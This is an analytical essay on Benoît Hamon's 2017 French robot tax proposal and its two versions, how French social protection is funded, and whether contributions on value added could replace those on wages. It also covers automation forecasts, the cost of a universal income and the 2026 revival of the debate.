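# Benoît Hamon's robot tax and the funding of social protection

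## What Hamon proposed in 2017 and why

In the 2017 French presidential campaign, Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate, proposed a robot tax, which would use the wealth that machines create to help pay for pensions, health care and other social protection. France raises most of that money from earnings. Hamon expected machines and software to take over a growing part of the work, and he wanted to keep social protection funded when they did. He presented one version of the tax in January and another in March, and they differ enough that an argument for one often doesn't support the other.

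Hamon was 49 and came from the left wing of the Socialist Party. He had been a junior minister for the social economy from 2012 and then education minister for a few months in 2014, until the prime minister, Manuel Valls, removed him along with other critics of the government's economic policy. Milner observed during the primary, in *Universal basic income and a tax on robots*, that Hamon could run as a challenger with relatively little of the government's record to defend. He beat Valls in the runoff of the Socialist primary on 29 January 2017, by 58.7% to 41.3%. In the first round of the presidential election, on 23 April, Hamon came fifth with 6.4% of the vote, the party's worst result since 1969, and so never had the chance to turn either form of the levy into a government bill.

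### How France pays for social protection

Social contributions are compulsory payments that fund French pensions, health cover, unemployment benefit and family benefits. Employees pay part of them out of their gross wages, and employers pay a further part, called employer contributions, on top of those wages. The base of a tax or contribution is the amount on which the state charges it, and for French social contributions this is mainly pay.

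In 2024 these contributions came to €554.4 billion, or 55.6% of the resources of French social protection, according to *Le financement de la protection sociale en 2024* (2025) by Drees, the statistical directorate of the social affairs ministries. The €554.4 billion includes €72.2 billion that nobody pays as a contribution in the ordinary sense. Drees adds this sum to represent benefits that employers provide directly, chiefly civil servants' pensions. Without it the share is 48.3%.

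Earnings fund a larger share of the system than that figure, because some of the taxes that also finance it fall on pay. The largest is the CSG, a tax on most kinds of income, which supplies 15.3% of the resources and raises about 70% of its revenue from work income. Taxes on wages and labour supply another 3.1%. Together with the contributions that people and firms actually pay, a little over 60% of the money depends on earnings. The share from contributions alone was higher when Hamon was campaigning, because the government shifted part of them to the CSG in 2018. That share has barely changed since 2019.

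The proposal also relies on the concept of value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. This value is divided among labour, capital and the state. Suppose a firm sells €10 million of goods a year and buys €6 million of materials, energy and services, so its value added is €4 million. It pays €2 million in gross wages, which at a rounded rate of 40% brings in €800,000 of social contributions. If the firm then installs machines and makes the same goods with half the wage bill, contributions fall to €400,000. Value added is still €4 million, but more of it goes to the owners.

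Social protection as a whole loses nothing if the people who left find equally well-paid work elsewhere. Otherwise, it loses their contributions and starts paying them unemployment benefit. Hamon gave an extreme example in an interview with the political scientist Virginie Martin (2019), saying that a firm that automated completely would be as rich as before and could escape social contributions altogether.

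In a 2019 working paper, *Les enjeux d'une taxe sur les robots*, the secretariat of the Conseil d'orientation des retraites, the French pensions advisory council, described the same fear but was not persuaded by it. It argued that firms automate to gain market share, so they tend to produce more and earn more taxable profit. The gains can also reach employees as higher pay or customers as lower prices, and across the economy, incomes and tax bases rise. This is a fair objection to extrapolating from one factory, but it does not settle the matter for a social protection system that relies heavily on wages for its funding. If profits grow and wages do not, that system will still be short of money in a richer country, unless the state changes its levies.

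### The January version and the March version

Hamon's primary campaign worded the levy in two ways. The digital policy think tank Renaissance Numérique collected the candidates' proposals in *Primaires de la gauche* (2017), dated 24 January. In it, Hamon promised to fund social protection by taxing the wealth that robots create. He argued that when a machine replaces a worker, most of the resulting wealth goes to shareholders. He would tax that wealth, "for example" by applying social contributions to it, so that it funded measures such as a universal income before it went to dividends. This version does not mention value added. The think tank reprinted the text in *Le programme numérique du Parti socialiste* (2017) in February, after Hamon had won the nomination.

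On his campaign website he was more definite. In the English translation in VICE's *A French Presidential Candidate Wants to Tax Robots to Save Human Workers*, he proposed charging social contributions, until then borne by labour alone, on "the whole of the added value". This would be much broader than a tax on the wealth robots create, which requires some way to identify that wealth. A charge on all value added would fall on every firm, including a hairdresser's that uses no robots, and each firm's bill would depend on how much value it added, whatever its mix of people and equipment.

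The January version used the value-added wording, which is the one Hamon later stood by. In 2019 he told Martin that the campaign had "marketed" the idea as a robot tax, and perhaps should have done it differently. He said it was an old Socialist proposal to charge employer contributions on value added instead of wages. He had relabelled it because he thought robots would resonate more with people, but other Socialists called it nonsense that would drive companies abroad. His account simplifies the January wording slightly, which covers social contributions in general, not just those of employers, and adds the rest of value added to a base that already includes wages.

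By March, Hamon had changed what the levy would fund. In his presidential programme he promised a "social contribution on robots", paid into a Work Transition Fund. The Fund was to create as many new jobs as disappeared and train employees to do them. Firms that automated and increased their workforce at the same time would be exempt. The passage is three sentences long and does not give a rate, a tax base or a definition of a robot. The programme still included the universal income, but as a separate promise with its own timetable, and Hamon no longer tied revenue from the levy to it.

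The March version changed the purpose of the levy. The January version would have altered how France funds pensions and health cover, and it could have been presented without the word "robot". The March version keeps the existing base and adds a separate charge, with the proceeds reserved for jobs and training. If automation did shrink the wage bill, the March version as written would support the pension and health accounts only indirectly, by getting people back into work. Hamon's strongest argument, that a fully automated firm pays no contributions, therefore supports the January version far better than the March version, on which he fought the election.

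Press accounts often confuse a tax on robots with a tax on firms' value added, and some had blurred the design before the March version existed. VICE quoted the sentence about all value added, then asked what a robot's "added value" might be, which is a difficulty for a tax on robots but not for one on firms' value added. Tech Monitor reported that a tax on goods and services produced by robots and automated machines would pay for the universal income. The think tank Fondation Concorde similarly attacked the plan in its *Analyse programme Hamon* (2017) for resting on the "absurd" idea that robots would be the only things creating value. Contributions on value added can be justified without that idea, because wages are a shrinking share of value added.

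### The forecasts Hamon relied on

During the primary, when unemployment in France was about 10%, Hamon said, "I expect that the digital revolution is going to make work increasingly rare" (AFP, *The French ponder 'joie de vivre' in a work-free future*, 2017). This expectation was his reason for proposing the levy, the universal income and a shorter working week to share out the remaining jobs. Valls replied that he was for "a society of work". He accepted that some jobs would go but said others would appear. Hamon later insisted that he had never been for the end of work, and pointed Martin to supporting research from Oxford University and the OECD.

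In the Oxford study, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They rated whole occupations. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at the tasks people do within their jobs, and estimated 9%. Much of the gap comes from this difference in method. Two bookkeepers share a job title, but if one of them spends half the week advising clients, a program that keeps accounts replaces only part of her work.

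The OECD then raised its estimate to 14%. Hamon told Martin that the OECD now expected the digital revolution to destroy 14% of jobs in Europe within 20 years, up from 9%. That is more than the OECD had claimed. As the Conseil d'orientation des retraites explained, the 14% (16% for France) was the share of jobs with an estimated probability of automation above 70%. Another 32% (33% for France) had a probability between 50% and 70%, and the OECD expected those jobs to change substantially. These are estimates of what machines might be able to take over. Whether a high-risk job disappears also depends on prices, demand for the product, and what other work the firm finds for people to do.

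Tech Monitor reported that in the first televised debate of the primary, Hamon said France could lose three million jobs to robots by 2020. If he did, the date was badly wrong. French payroll employment grew in 2017, 2018 and 2019. It fell in 2020 because of the pandemic but still ended that year above its level at the end of 2016, and by the end of 2024 it was well over a million above that level. This doesn't prove that machines eliminated no jobs, since firms may have created others, but the funding argument depends on total employment, which did not fall as predicted.

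Industrial robots were never likely to cause a loss on that scale. The Conseil d'orientation des retraites cited the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated from American data that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the employment rate by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. France had 154 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2018, and manufacturing employs roughly a tenth of French workers, so France had about 1.5 robots per 1,000 workers overall. If the American estimate applied to France, which is a large assumption, all of the country's industrial robots together would have lowered the employment rate by roughly a quarter to a half of a percentage point. That is perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 jobs, a small fraction of three million. Germany had more than twice France's density of robots and a much lower unemployment rate, though a comparison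 between two countries proves little about cause.

The base did not dry up either. According to Drees, social contributions rose 19%, from €464.4 billion in 2019 to €554.4 billion in 2024. Consumer prices rose about 15% over the same period, so most of the increase was inflation, but there was some real growth. A little of the increase came from policy rather than wages, because in 2024 the government lowered the pay ceilings below which employers get reduced rates.

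### What the evidence looked like in 2026

The forecasts Hamon used are now dated, and they concerned a different technology. Generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request, has shifted the debate from factory work to office work. Economists can also begin to measure effects they could only project in 2017.

So far, the effects of AI on employment have shown up among the young. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, Banque de France (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs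 was 19% below that of their peers. This matters little so far for the funding of social protection, because beginners earn less than average and each missing hire costs the system relatively little in the first years. It would matter much more if those young people never caught up, or if firms began employing fewer people at every age.

Projections of automation's effect on jobs are no more settled than they were in 2017. The economist Simon Bunel told the National Assembly's social affairs committee on 8 April 2026 that estimates of the share of jobs exposed to automation in developed economies ran from 5% to 60% (Assemblée nationale, *Effets structurels prévisibles de l'intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l'emploi*, 2026). At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Frédéric Valletoux, quoted a 2023 OECD figure that put 27% of French jobs at high risk. Laure Baquero, who is in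 charge of forecasts at the unemployment insurance body Unedic, said the estimates varied because the studies differed in how capable they assumed AI to be, how they classified occupations, and whether they allowed for work that society or the law might not let AI do.

Danielle Simonnet, an ecologist member, reminded the committee of the Oxford forecast, which she gave as 40% of American jobs, and said that most of those occupations still existed. She was right, but the forecast still had some years to go and the technology has changed since it was made. Axelle Arquié, an economist who studies threatened and emerging jobs, told the same hearing that AI could now automate complex cognitive tasks, including ones that require reasoning and creativity. She said that systems that carry out whole chains of tasks had hardly been deployed, and that only a third of American firms had tried even an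 exploratory project. Low job losses in early 2026 therefore partly reflect how little firms had used the technology.

Bunel's own research covers AI from before 2021. Firms that adopted it cut the jobs it was aimed at, but their productivity gains allowed them to add others. This is close to what Valls had predicted in 2017, but the finding covers only firms that adopted AI, some of which will have grown at the expense of competitors, and the systems were older and narrower.

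Arquié's warning about public finances does not depend on which of these projections is right. Even if new jobs eventually replace the old ones, she argued, the state will lose revenue from the high salaries that disappear, possibly for several years, while spending more on unemployment benefit. She also pointed to the rise of a few dominant "superstar" firms, which tends to lower labour's share of value added. Hamon had based his case on the number of jobs, and he was wrong about that number in the years that followed. But a system funded from pay can run short even when employment is at a record high, if wages grow more slowly than the rest of the economy.

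## Charging social contributions on value added instead of wages

Hamon wanted to solve that problem with the old Socialist plan that he had relabelled a robot tax. If the state charged a firm on its value added, what it owed would depend on what it produced, regardless of how few people it employed. He told Martin that critics who warned of companies fleeing hadn't read his programme. But the programme he put to voters in March contained the separate contribution on robots and left out the switch to value added.

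The plan was old and only partly Socialist in origin. In *Les cotisations sociales à la charge des employeurs* (1998), the economist Edmond Malinvaud traced the debate to the mid-1970s, when labour costs and unemployment were both rising. Governments set aside the idea of a value-added base in the early 1980s, but it returned in the 1990s. In 1997 Jean-François Chadelat, a social affairs inspector, recommended it in a report commissioned by the conservative prime minister Alain Juppé. Juppé's Socialist successor, Lionel Jospin, then asked for Malinvaud's view, which was unfavourable. Malinvaud thought the switch would probably do less for employment in the long run than funding the same cut in employer contributions through VAT or the CSG, even before counting any discouragement to entrepreneurs. President Jacques Chirac, another conservative, was the next to push for the idea, in January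 2006.

### How the switch works

In a simple example, two firms, A and B, each have value added of 100. A pays wages of 60, while B relies more on machines and pays wages of 20. A 30% charge on wages raises 18 from A and 6 from B, or 24 in total. Because value added is a wider base, a 12% charge on it raises the same amount, with each firm paying 12. This cuts A's bill by 6 and raises B's by 6. If B then replaced its remaining staff with machines and kept its value added at 100, it would owe nothing under the charge on wages but would still owe 12 under the charge on value added.

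| | 30% on wages, before | 30% on wages, after B automates | 12% on value added, before | 12% on value added, after B automates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 18 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Firm B | 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 24 | 18 | 24 | 24 |

The switch also reduces what B gains by automating. Under the wage charge, its last employees cost it 26 a year, 20 in pay and 6 in contributions. Under the value-added charge, they cost 20, because B would still owe 12 in contributions if it dismissed them. A machine that does their work for 23 a year is therefore worth buying under the wage charge but not under the value-added charge.

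This holds only if B buys the machine. If B rents it, or pays a software company for a service that does the same work, the fee counts as a purchase from another firm and is deducted from B's value added. With a fee of 23, B's value added falls to 77 and its bill to a little over 9. The supplier's value added rises instead, but this doesn't help fund French pensions if the supplier is abroad.

A contribution on value added would still tax labour, because a new employee who adds to a firm's value added also adds to its bill. In a reply to the Assemblée nationale, the government estimated that 65% of a contribution on value added, before deducting depreciation, would fall on labour and 35% on capital.

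### The government's study of 2006

Chirac wanted employer contributions to have a base that was fairer and better for jobs, according to the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi (2006), an advisory council on employment. In a report on 30 May, a working group of officials compared several ways of moving part of the contributions off wages, including a contribution on value added and a rise in VAT. It mainly tested a small change, which would have cut employer contributions by 2.1 points, worth about €9 billion or 0.5% of GDP, and recovered the money from the new base.

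According to the finance committee of the Sénat, Treasury economists estimated that the value-added version would add 28,000 jobs after two years, compared with 23,000 for VAT. The cut in contributions would create 88,000 jobs, and the new charge would destroy 60,000. In the long run the two effects would cancel out, leaving employment unchanged and investment 0.3% lower. The Centre d'analyse stratégique's *La réforme du financement de la protection sociale* (2006), an official synthesis, gives a long-run loss of 4,000 jobs, which is also close to zero.

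Hamon's account implies a far larger switch. In *Contribution sur la valeur ajoutée*, Timbeau, Blot and colleagues (2006), at the economic research institute OFCE, used a typical firm whose employer contributions equal 16% of its value added, so replacing them all would require a rate of roughly 16%. None of these 2006 studies simulated a complete switch, and their estimates for large partial ones contradict each other. Timbeau and colleagues simulated a shift of 10 points of contributions, or about €43 billion at the working group's conversion rate. They found about 130,000 extra jobs after four years, but only 86,000 after eight, because lower unemployment pushed up wages and prices. The Treasury estimated that its largest scenario, a shift of €46.6 billion, would lead to a loss of 190,000 jobs.

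Much of this gap probably comes from how low pay is handled. Timbeau and colleagues treated all labour as one kind. In their calculation, moving contributions worth one point of value added to the new base makes labour about 0.5% cheaper and capital 1% more expensive, so firms use more people and fewer machines. The OFCE team's central estimate was that a 1% change in the relative cost of labour and capital shifts the mix firms use by 0.45%. The switch would create no jobs if firms did not respond, and almost 250,000 if the mix shifted by a full 1%.

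The Treasury economists took into account that France had already exempted employers from most contributions at the minimum wage. Cutting contributions by more than 2.1 points does little more for a firm that employs cleaners on the minimum wage, but the firm still pays the new charge, so its labour becomes more expensive. A government could keep a concession for low-paid work under the new system, but everyone else would then pay a higher rate. Hamon didn't say whether he would keep one.

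Timbeau and colleagues estimated how the 10-point shift would have affected different sectors. They excluded property and non-market services, and needed a charge of 5.3% on the value added of the rest. Farming would have lost €900 million a year, energy €600 million and construction €300 million. Services to individuals would have gained €600 million, and business services and makers of capital equipment €400 million each. If the charge had covered property too, that sector would have paid a net €8.5 billion, because companies that let buildings collect large rents and have hardly any staff. The sectors that lose most mainly own buildings, land and power stations rather than the robots in Hamon's slogan, and the industry that builds machines gains.

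The Conseil d'analyse économique, the prime minister's panel of economists, expected the new charge to have significant running costs and uncertain, probably small benefits (De Boissieu and Guesnerie, 2006, *Avis du CAE sur le projet d'élargissement de l'assiette des cotisations sociales*). The employment council was also very sceptical, and France did not make the switch.

### Objections and replies

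A charge on value added falls on a warehouse or a vineyard as much as on a robot. That is a defect for anyone who wants to slow automation, but it makes funding pensions easier because no inspector has to decide what a robot is. Including depreciation in the base is harder to defend, because part of what B earns each year only pays for replacing worn-out machines. If its machines lose 30 in value a year, only 70 of its 100 in value added is income to anybody, but a 12% charge on the gross figure still takes 12. The economists on the panel agreed almost unanimously that the base should exclude depreciation.

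Deducting depreciation from value added strengthens another objection, because the remainder is mostly wages and profits, which the state already taxes. De Boissieu and Guesnerie concluded that a charge on this net base would have roughly the same effect as cutting employer contributions and raising corporation tax, and asked why France should create a new tax to do that. According to the Centre d'analyse stratégique's figures, one point on gross value added would have raised €9 billion in 2006 and one point on corporation tax €1.3 billion, so matching one point on value added would have taken about seven points of corporation tax. The rate on value added can be lower mainly because most of the charge still falls on the value that labour produces. The charge would, however, provide steadier revenue for pensions, which must be paid every month, because value added fluctuates less than profits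 over the economic cycle.

France already has a tax on value added, the CVAE. It took over part of the role of an older local business tax in 2010, and its top rate was 1.5% when Hamon ran for president. Governments have since cut it to reduce the burden on production. Under the timetable in the finance act of February 2025, the top rate is 0.28% in 2026 and 2027, and the tax disappears in 2030. Hamon would have needed a rate far above 1.5%, so policy has moved in the opposite direction from his proposal.

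One practical objection in 2006 was that firms and inspectors would struggle to calculate and check value added. The CVAE weakens that objection, because they have now done both for more than fifteen years. Small businesses are still a difficulty. The government told the Assemblée nationale that the studies had recognised them as a special case, and the working group wanted either to exempt the very smallest or to let them use a flat-rate calculation. A self-employed plumber's own earnings count as profit, so he would pay the new charge without any cut in employer contributions on them.

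European law was another worry, because EU countries may not levy a second VAT. In October 2006 the European Court of Justice accepted IRAP, an Italian regional tax on what firms produce, reasoning that it was not proportional to the price of each sale and that Italy had not designed it to be passed on to customers as VAT is. A French contribution with the same features would also be lawful.

Hamon dismissed the fear that firms would leave or invest less, but the economic panel pointed out that capital is the most mobile factor of production. Timbeau and colleagues partly answered this concern by showing that sectors which export a lot are no more capital-intensive on average than the others, so exporters as a group would neither gain nor lose. They also suggested that cheaper labour might attract as many firms as more expensive capital drove away, but this was an assumption of their simulation,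 and they warned that firms could reduce their contributions by moving assets elsewhere in the EU.

The policy is meant to discourage some investment, as when B keeps its staff because the machine at 23 a year no longer saves money. This lowers productivity. In the OFCE simulation, output per hour is 0.7% lower after four years, so part of the gain in jobs comes from needing more work to produce the same goods. That may be a fair trade-off in a country with mass unemployment, but it is a poor one in a country that is short of workers and has more pensioners to support every year.

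The Conseil d'orientation des retraites argued that the gains from automation turn up in other tax bases, and that the policy question is then whether the state taxes all those bases alike or goes easier on the ones that can move abroad. If automation raises B's value added from 100 to 120, the wage charge still collects nothing from B, while the value-added charge collects 14.4. If B passes its gains on as lower prices and its value added drops to 80, it pays 9.6, and the rest of the gain goes to its customers. The council's argument weighs against a special tax on robots, but it supports a tax base that tracks productivity gains wherever they appear.

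The benefit depends on wages growing more slowly than value added, which does not always happen. Timbeau and colleagues calculated that labour's share of value added fell by more than ten points between 1981 and 1998. But in the Conseil d'analyse économique's *Contributions sur le projet d'élargissement de l'assiette des cotisations sociales employeurs*, Philippe Aghion and Élie Cohen put it at 58% in both 1993 and 2004. Over those years a value-added base would have grown no faster than wages.

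Firms may also pass the charge on to consumers. In the Treasury's simulation, the new contribution raised consumer prices by 0.8% after two years, but the cut in employer contributions lowered them by the same amount, leaving consumer prices unchanged overall. The effect would still differ between consumers, depending on what they buy. Timbeau and colleagues expected labour-intensive services to become cheaper and the price of the property sector's value added to rise by almost 5% if the charge covered that sector, in which case tenants would pay much of the increase.

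Hamon wanted shareholders to pay, but in the working group's long-run model labour bears the whole charge, whichever base the state uses. The model assumes that investors can take their money anywhere and will accept no less than the return they get elsewhere. This assumption is extreme, since farmland and power stations cannot be moved abroad, and the economic panel found the group's long-run tools rather crude. Even so, employees would probably bear some of the charge through slower pay growth.

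Emmanuel Macron had faced the question as economy minister in May 2016, when the deputy Jacques Krabal asked for a specific tax on robots or the goods they make. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Conséquences de la robotisation sur le système d'assurance sociale et l'emploi*, Macron replied that France had installed a fifth as many robots as Germany in the 1990s and that this had not saved French jobs. He declined to treat robots as the enemy of employment, but he agreed that digital technology threatened the mid-skilled jobs whose pay had long funded the social model. He said the country had to rethink its "tax and social base", as it had begun to do with the CSG and with taxes on capital and pollution. Like Hamon, he wanted social protection to depend less on wages, but he planned to achieve this through existing taxes and training.

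### Whether machines deserve a tax of their own

A charge on value added treats robots like any other capital. Anyone who wants to tax robots separately has to show that they differ from other machines in a way that matters for tax. The Conseil d'orientation des retraites noted that, in some economists' models, robots replace labour more readily than older equipment does.

A result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 is an argument against a special tax on robots. It holds that a government should tax what people earn or consume, but not what firms use in production, because taxing those inputs makes the economy produce less from the same resources. The proof assumes that the government can set separate taxes on different kinds of labour. In practice, tax offices see how much a person earns but cannot easily tax her less because a robot competes with her. Two papers start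 from this limitation.

Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), modelled an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive, so cheaper robots lower routine wages and raise non-routine ones. People choose their occupation when they are young and cannot change it later. A tax on robots narrows the wage gap, and the best rate is a few per cent while older routine workers, who chose their occupation before robots became cheap, are still working. Once they retire, the best rate is zero, because younger people have been able to choose knowing about the new technology. This reasoning fits the March version of Hamon's levy, with its fund for people whose jobs disappear, better than it fits a permanent change in how France pays for pensions.

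Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning made fewer assumptions about how robots work in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023). Their formula for the best tax depends on how much robots change wages at each level of the pay scale, how strongly income tax discourages work, and how much weight the government gives to equality. Using American estimates of robots' effect on wages, they calculated a best tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value.

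Neither paper offers a way to fund social protection. Both justify the tax by its effect on wage inequality, and it would raise little money. France had 154 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2018, or roughly 40,000 machines. If each were worth €100,000, a 3.7% tax on their value would raise about €150 million, while social contributions raised €554 billion in 2024. Hamon wanted a source of money that would grow as machines spread, but Costinot and Werning found that the best tax rate can fall as robots become cheaper and more common, even while inequality grows.

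## What the money was meant to pay for

Hamon's programme gives no figure for what the robot levy would raise. In January he had promised the money to social protection and the universal income, and in March to the Work Transition Fund. The think tank Institut Montaigne costed his programme in *Programme de Benoit Hamon*, drawing partly on the campaign's budget plan, but left out the levy because the campaign had not specified how to calculate it. The think tank understood that part of the proceeds would still go to the universal income, although Hamon's programme mentions only the Fund.

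### The Work Transition Fund

Hamon did not say what it would cost to replace every lost job and retrain employees. If it took €20,000 in subsidies and training to get one person into new work, the Fund would need €2 billion for every 100,000 jobs lost. The roughly €150 million from a 3.7% tax on industrial robots would be enough for about 7,500 people.

Institut Montaigne pointed out that exempting firms that automated and took on staff would spare a large share of the firms Hamon was targeting. Bunel's finding that firms adopting AI also added jobs suggests the same. The tax would fall on firms that automate without adding staff, some of which will be automating because they are in trouble.

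The Conseil d'orientation des retraites considered charging contributions on a robot's imputed wage, meaning the wage a person would have earned for the same task. It reasoned that these contributions could pay for unemployment benefit, because robots put people out of work, but logically not for sickness or old-age benefits, because robots do not fall ill or grow old. This treats contributions as insurance premiums for whoever does the work. But in the French pension system, this year's contributions pay this year's pensioners, who need the money whether a person or a machine does the job.

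### The universal income and its cost

The universal income was a far bigger promise. In autumn 2016 Hamon proposed €750 a month for every adult, on top of existing housing, family and other benefits, according to BIEN, a network that promotes basic income. By March 2017 he had divided the plan into stages. From 2018 a first payment would top up the incomes of employees, self-employed people and students who had less than €2,200 net a month, with priority for the poorest. A conference with unions and employers would then plan the extension to everyone and the increase to €750, but he set no date for either.

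In one of the programme's examples, a childminder on half the minimum wage goes from €576 a month to €973. In another, a couple who both earn the minimum wage go from €2,304 to €2,694, a gain of €195 each. These two examples and a third about a student are consistent with a monthly payment of €600, reduced by about 35 cents for each euro of net pay. At that rate the payment would stop at net pay of about €1,700 a month, so either the reduction would be smaller at higher pay or the examples do not match the €2,200 ceiling.

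Because the payment shrinks as pay rises, the first stage costs a fraction of the full scheme. Institut Montaigne estimated it at €36 billion to €42 billion a year. It assumed €600 a month for people on the minimum income benefit and for 18- to 25-year-olds outside their parents' tax household, and a payment for employees earning up to 1.9 times the minimum wage. In *« RUE »*, Madec and Timbeau of OFCE used a model that applies the rules to a sample of households. They put the net cost at €45 billion to €50 billion and found that the scheme would make France one of the most equal countries in the European Union.

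Fondation Concorde estimated that raising the minimum income benefit by 10% and extending it to six million young people would cost €45 billion. This is close to the OFCE estimate, but largely by coincidence, because Fondation Concorde did not include a top-up for low-paid employees.

The full scheme would have cost about €468 billion a year, or a fifth of GDP, since €750 a month is €9,000 a year and France had about 52 million adults. Hamon's 2016 figure was €300 billion, which would pay for only 33 million people. He could not close the gap by scrapping housing and family benefits, because he meant to keep them. The communist site Initiative communiste attributed to him a range of €300 billion to €450 billion, and only the top of it is close to the full cost. Opponents' estimates of more than €400 billion fit the calculation, as does Fondation Concorde's €473 billion.

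Supporters replied that the gross total is misleading. In Alternatives économiques' *Le revenu universel socle d'une refondation protection sociale* (2017), the economist and Socialist deputy Pierre-Alain Muet argued that transfers of several hundred billion euros have no concrete reality if the state collects the tax at source. An engineer who receives €600 a month and pays €600 more in income tax is no better or worse off, although the accounts show a transfer of €7,200 a year. This argument works well for a universal income funded through income tax, but if a levy on firms funds it instead, the engineer keeps her €600 and the state has to find the whole gross amount.

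### The other revenue

In 2016 Hamon named €188 billion of revenue for the full scheme. He expected €24 billion from taxing the income of individuals instead of households, €84 billion from closing tax loopholes and €80 billion from fighting tax evasion. He also suggested taxing wealth and digital technology, but BIEN reported no amounts for those. Even if the state had collected all €188 billion, he would have been €112 billion short of his own total and €280 billion short of the real total.

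The individual sources of revenue were also doubtful. Institut Montaigne put the gain from individual taxation at €19 billion and called the effect of the wider income tax reform uncertain. By March the campaign expected only €11 billion from fighting tax evasion and avoidance, about a seventh of the earlier figure for evasion alone.

Institut Montaigne identified €10 billion for the first stage from halving the CICE, a tax credit that refunded employers part of the wages of low- and middle-paid staff. Its central estimate of the stage's cost was €39 billion, which left €29 billion to find. Halving the credit would also have made those staff more expensive to employ, even though Hamon wanted social protection to depend less on wages.

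The think tank counted €104 billion a year of new spending and €21.6 billion of new revenue across the whole programme. Hamon expected faster growth to help, peaking at 2.5% in 2019, a rate France had not reached since 2004. Other candidates were also vague about funding, and OFCE complained that this prevented a complete assessment of the candidates' programmes.

### What a charge on value added could raise

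The January version would have needed a higher rate to fill the gap. A switch that leaves total revenue unchanged, as in the example of the two firms, only protects existing funding if wages later fall behind.

If labour's share of value added fell by ten points again, as it did from 1981 to 1998, that protection would be worth roughly €30 billion a year, the difference between what contributions on value added and contributions on wages would raise. This is a large sum for the pension system but less than the cost of the first stage of the universal income. One point on companies' gross value added raised €9 billion in 2006 and was worth about €11 billion when Hamon ran, because French GDP had grown by about a quarter in money terms. Labour's share was 58% of value added and employer contributions were 16% of it. Each point that labour's share loses therefore cuts contributions on wages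 by almost 0.3% of value added, or about €3 billion a year, while contributions on value added hold steady.

Paying for a universal income this way would take these additional rates:

| Scheme | Annual cost | Extra points on companies' value added |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, Institut Montaigne's central estimate | €39 billion | 3.5 |
| Full scheme, Hamon's 2016 figure | €300 billion | 27 |
| Full scheme, €750 for 52 million adults | €468 billion | 43 |

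These points come on top of the 16 or so that would replace employer contributions. Labour's share is 58% of value added, which leaves firms 42% to cover worn-out equipment, other taxes and profit. Another 27 points would take nearly two thirds of that, and 43 points would take all of it. Firms would cut pay, raise prices or close long before then. People would therefore pay for much of their own universal income, and the tax base would shrink.

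Another problem with a robot tax is that its two aims conflict. The Conseil d'orientation des retraites described the appeal of such a tax as double: it would slow the replacement of people by making robots more expensive, and it would secure the funding of social protection. But the more the tax discourages firms from buying robots, the less money it raises. If a firm responds to a charge of €10,000 per robot by buying 50 robots instead of 100, the state collects €500,000 instead of €1 million.

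If a robot tax led firms to buy fewer robots, it would raise less money. That is tolerable for the Work Transition Fund, because fewer robots also mean fewer people to retrain. Pension funds would still receive contributions from the people who kept their jobs. A robot tax is least suited to funding the universal income, which would cost the same however few robots firms bought. A charge on all value added would largely avoid this problem, because a firm that kept its old equipment would still owe it.

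### Bargaining power for workers

Hamon wanted the universal income to give workers more bargaining power as well as compensate people for lost jobs. He told Martin that people who do not live on their wages alone can negotiate with their employer. He believed business leaders resisted the idea more because of the power it would give each worker than because of the taxes.

This reasoning has a history on the French left. Riché (2026), in *Le revenu universel, de Thomas Paine à Sam Altman*, traced part of Hamon's programme to Utopia, a group close to the Socialist Party that drew on the philosopher André Gorz. In 1994 Gorz opposed a universal income because he feared it would deepen the divide between people with secure jobs and those left with casual ones. From 1997 he supported a universal income high enough to live on, as a way to free people from dependence on the market.

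Critics on the left objected that employers would use the payment to cut wages. If an employee on €1,300 a month starts receiving €800 from the state, her employer may decide that she can manage on less. Hamon answered with the case of a nursing home care assistant on the same wage. If she went half-time, she would have €650 in pay plus the €800, or €1,450, which is more than she earned before. Nursing homes would then run short of staff and have to offer better pay and conditions. He admitted that this was still theory, that it required a reform of working hours, and that it would work less well where employers could easily find other candidates.

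His answer holds for the full universal income but not for the first stage he put to voters. Under the programme's own examples, a care assistant on the minimum wage would have about €1,347 a month full-time and €973 half-time. Halving her hours would cost her €374 a month and leave her with less than she earned full-time before the reform. The scheme would improve her position, since she would lose €576 without it, but she could still hardly threaten to leave her job.

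Fondation Concorde raised a similar objection about rents, arguing that landlords in places such as Paris would charge more once every tenant had an extra €750. Hamon's answer does not address this objection, because a care assistant who can choose to work fewer hours still needs somewhere to live.

### The revival of 2026

In 2026 the most prominent advocates of a universal income were the heads of technology companies. Elon Musk was promising a "high" universal income, which he expected AI's productivity to make affordable, according to Riché. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already organised an experiment that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. On 6 April OpenAI released *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper of policy proposals, which the company describes on its website as "early and exploratory".

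Part of the paper is close to what Hamon said in 2017. Angelo (2026) reported in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* that OpenAI suggested raising more from capital gains, corporate income and AI profits, and looking into "taxes related to automated labor". OpenAI also proposed a four-day week without a pay cut. In Le Monde's *Pour éviter que l'IA ne crée de l'exclusion* (2026), the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who has argued for a universal income since 1982, distinguished OpenAI's position from Musk's. He said OpenAI was mainly concerned with how to fund public services, social security and a universal dividend as value shifts from labour to capital, while Musk seemed more worried that large numbers of people would become economically useless and revolt.

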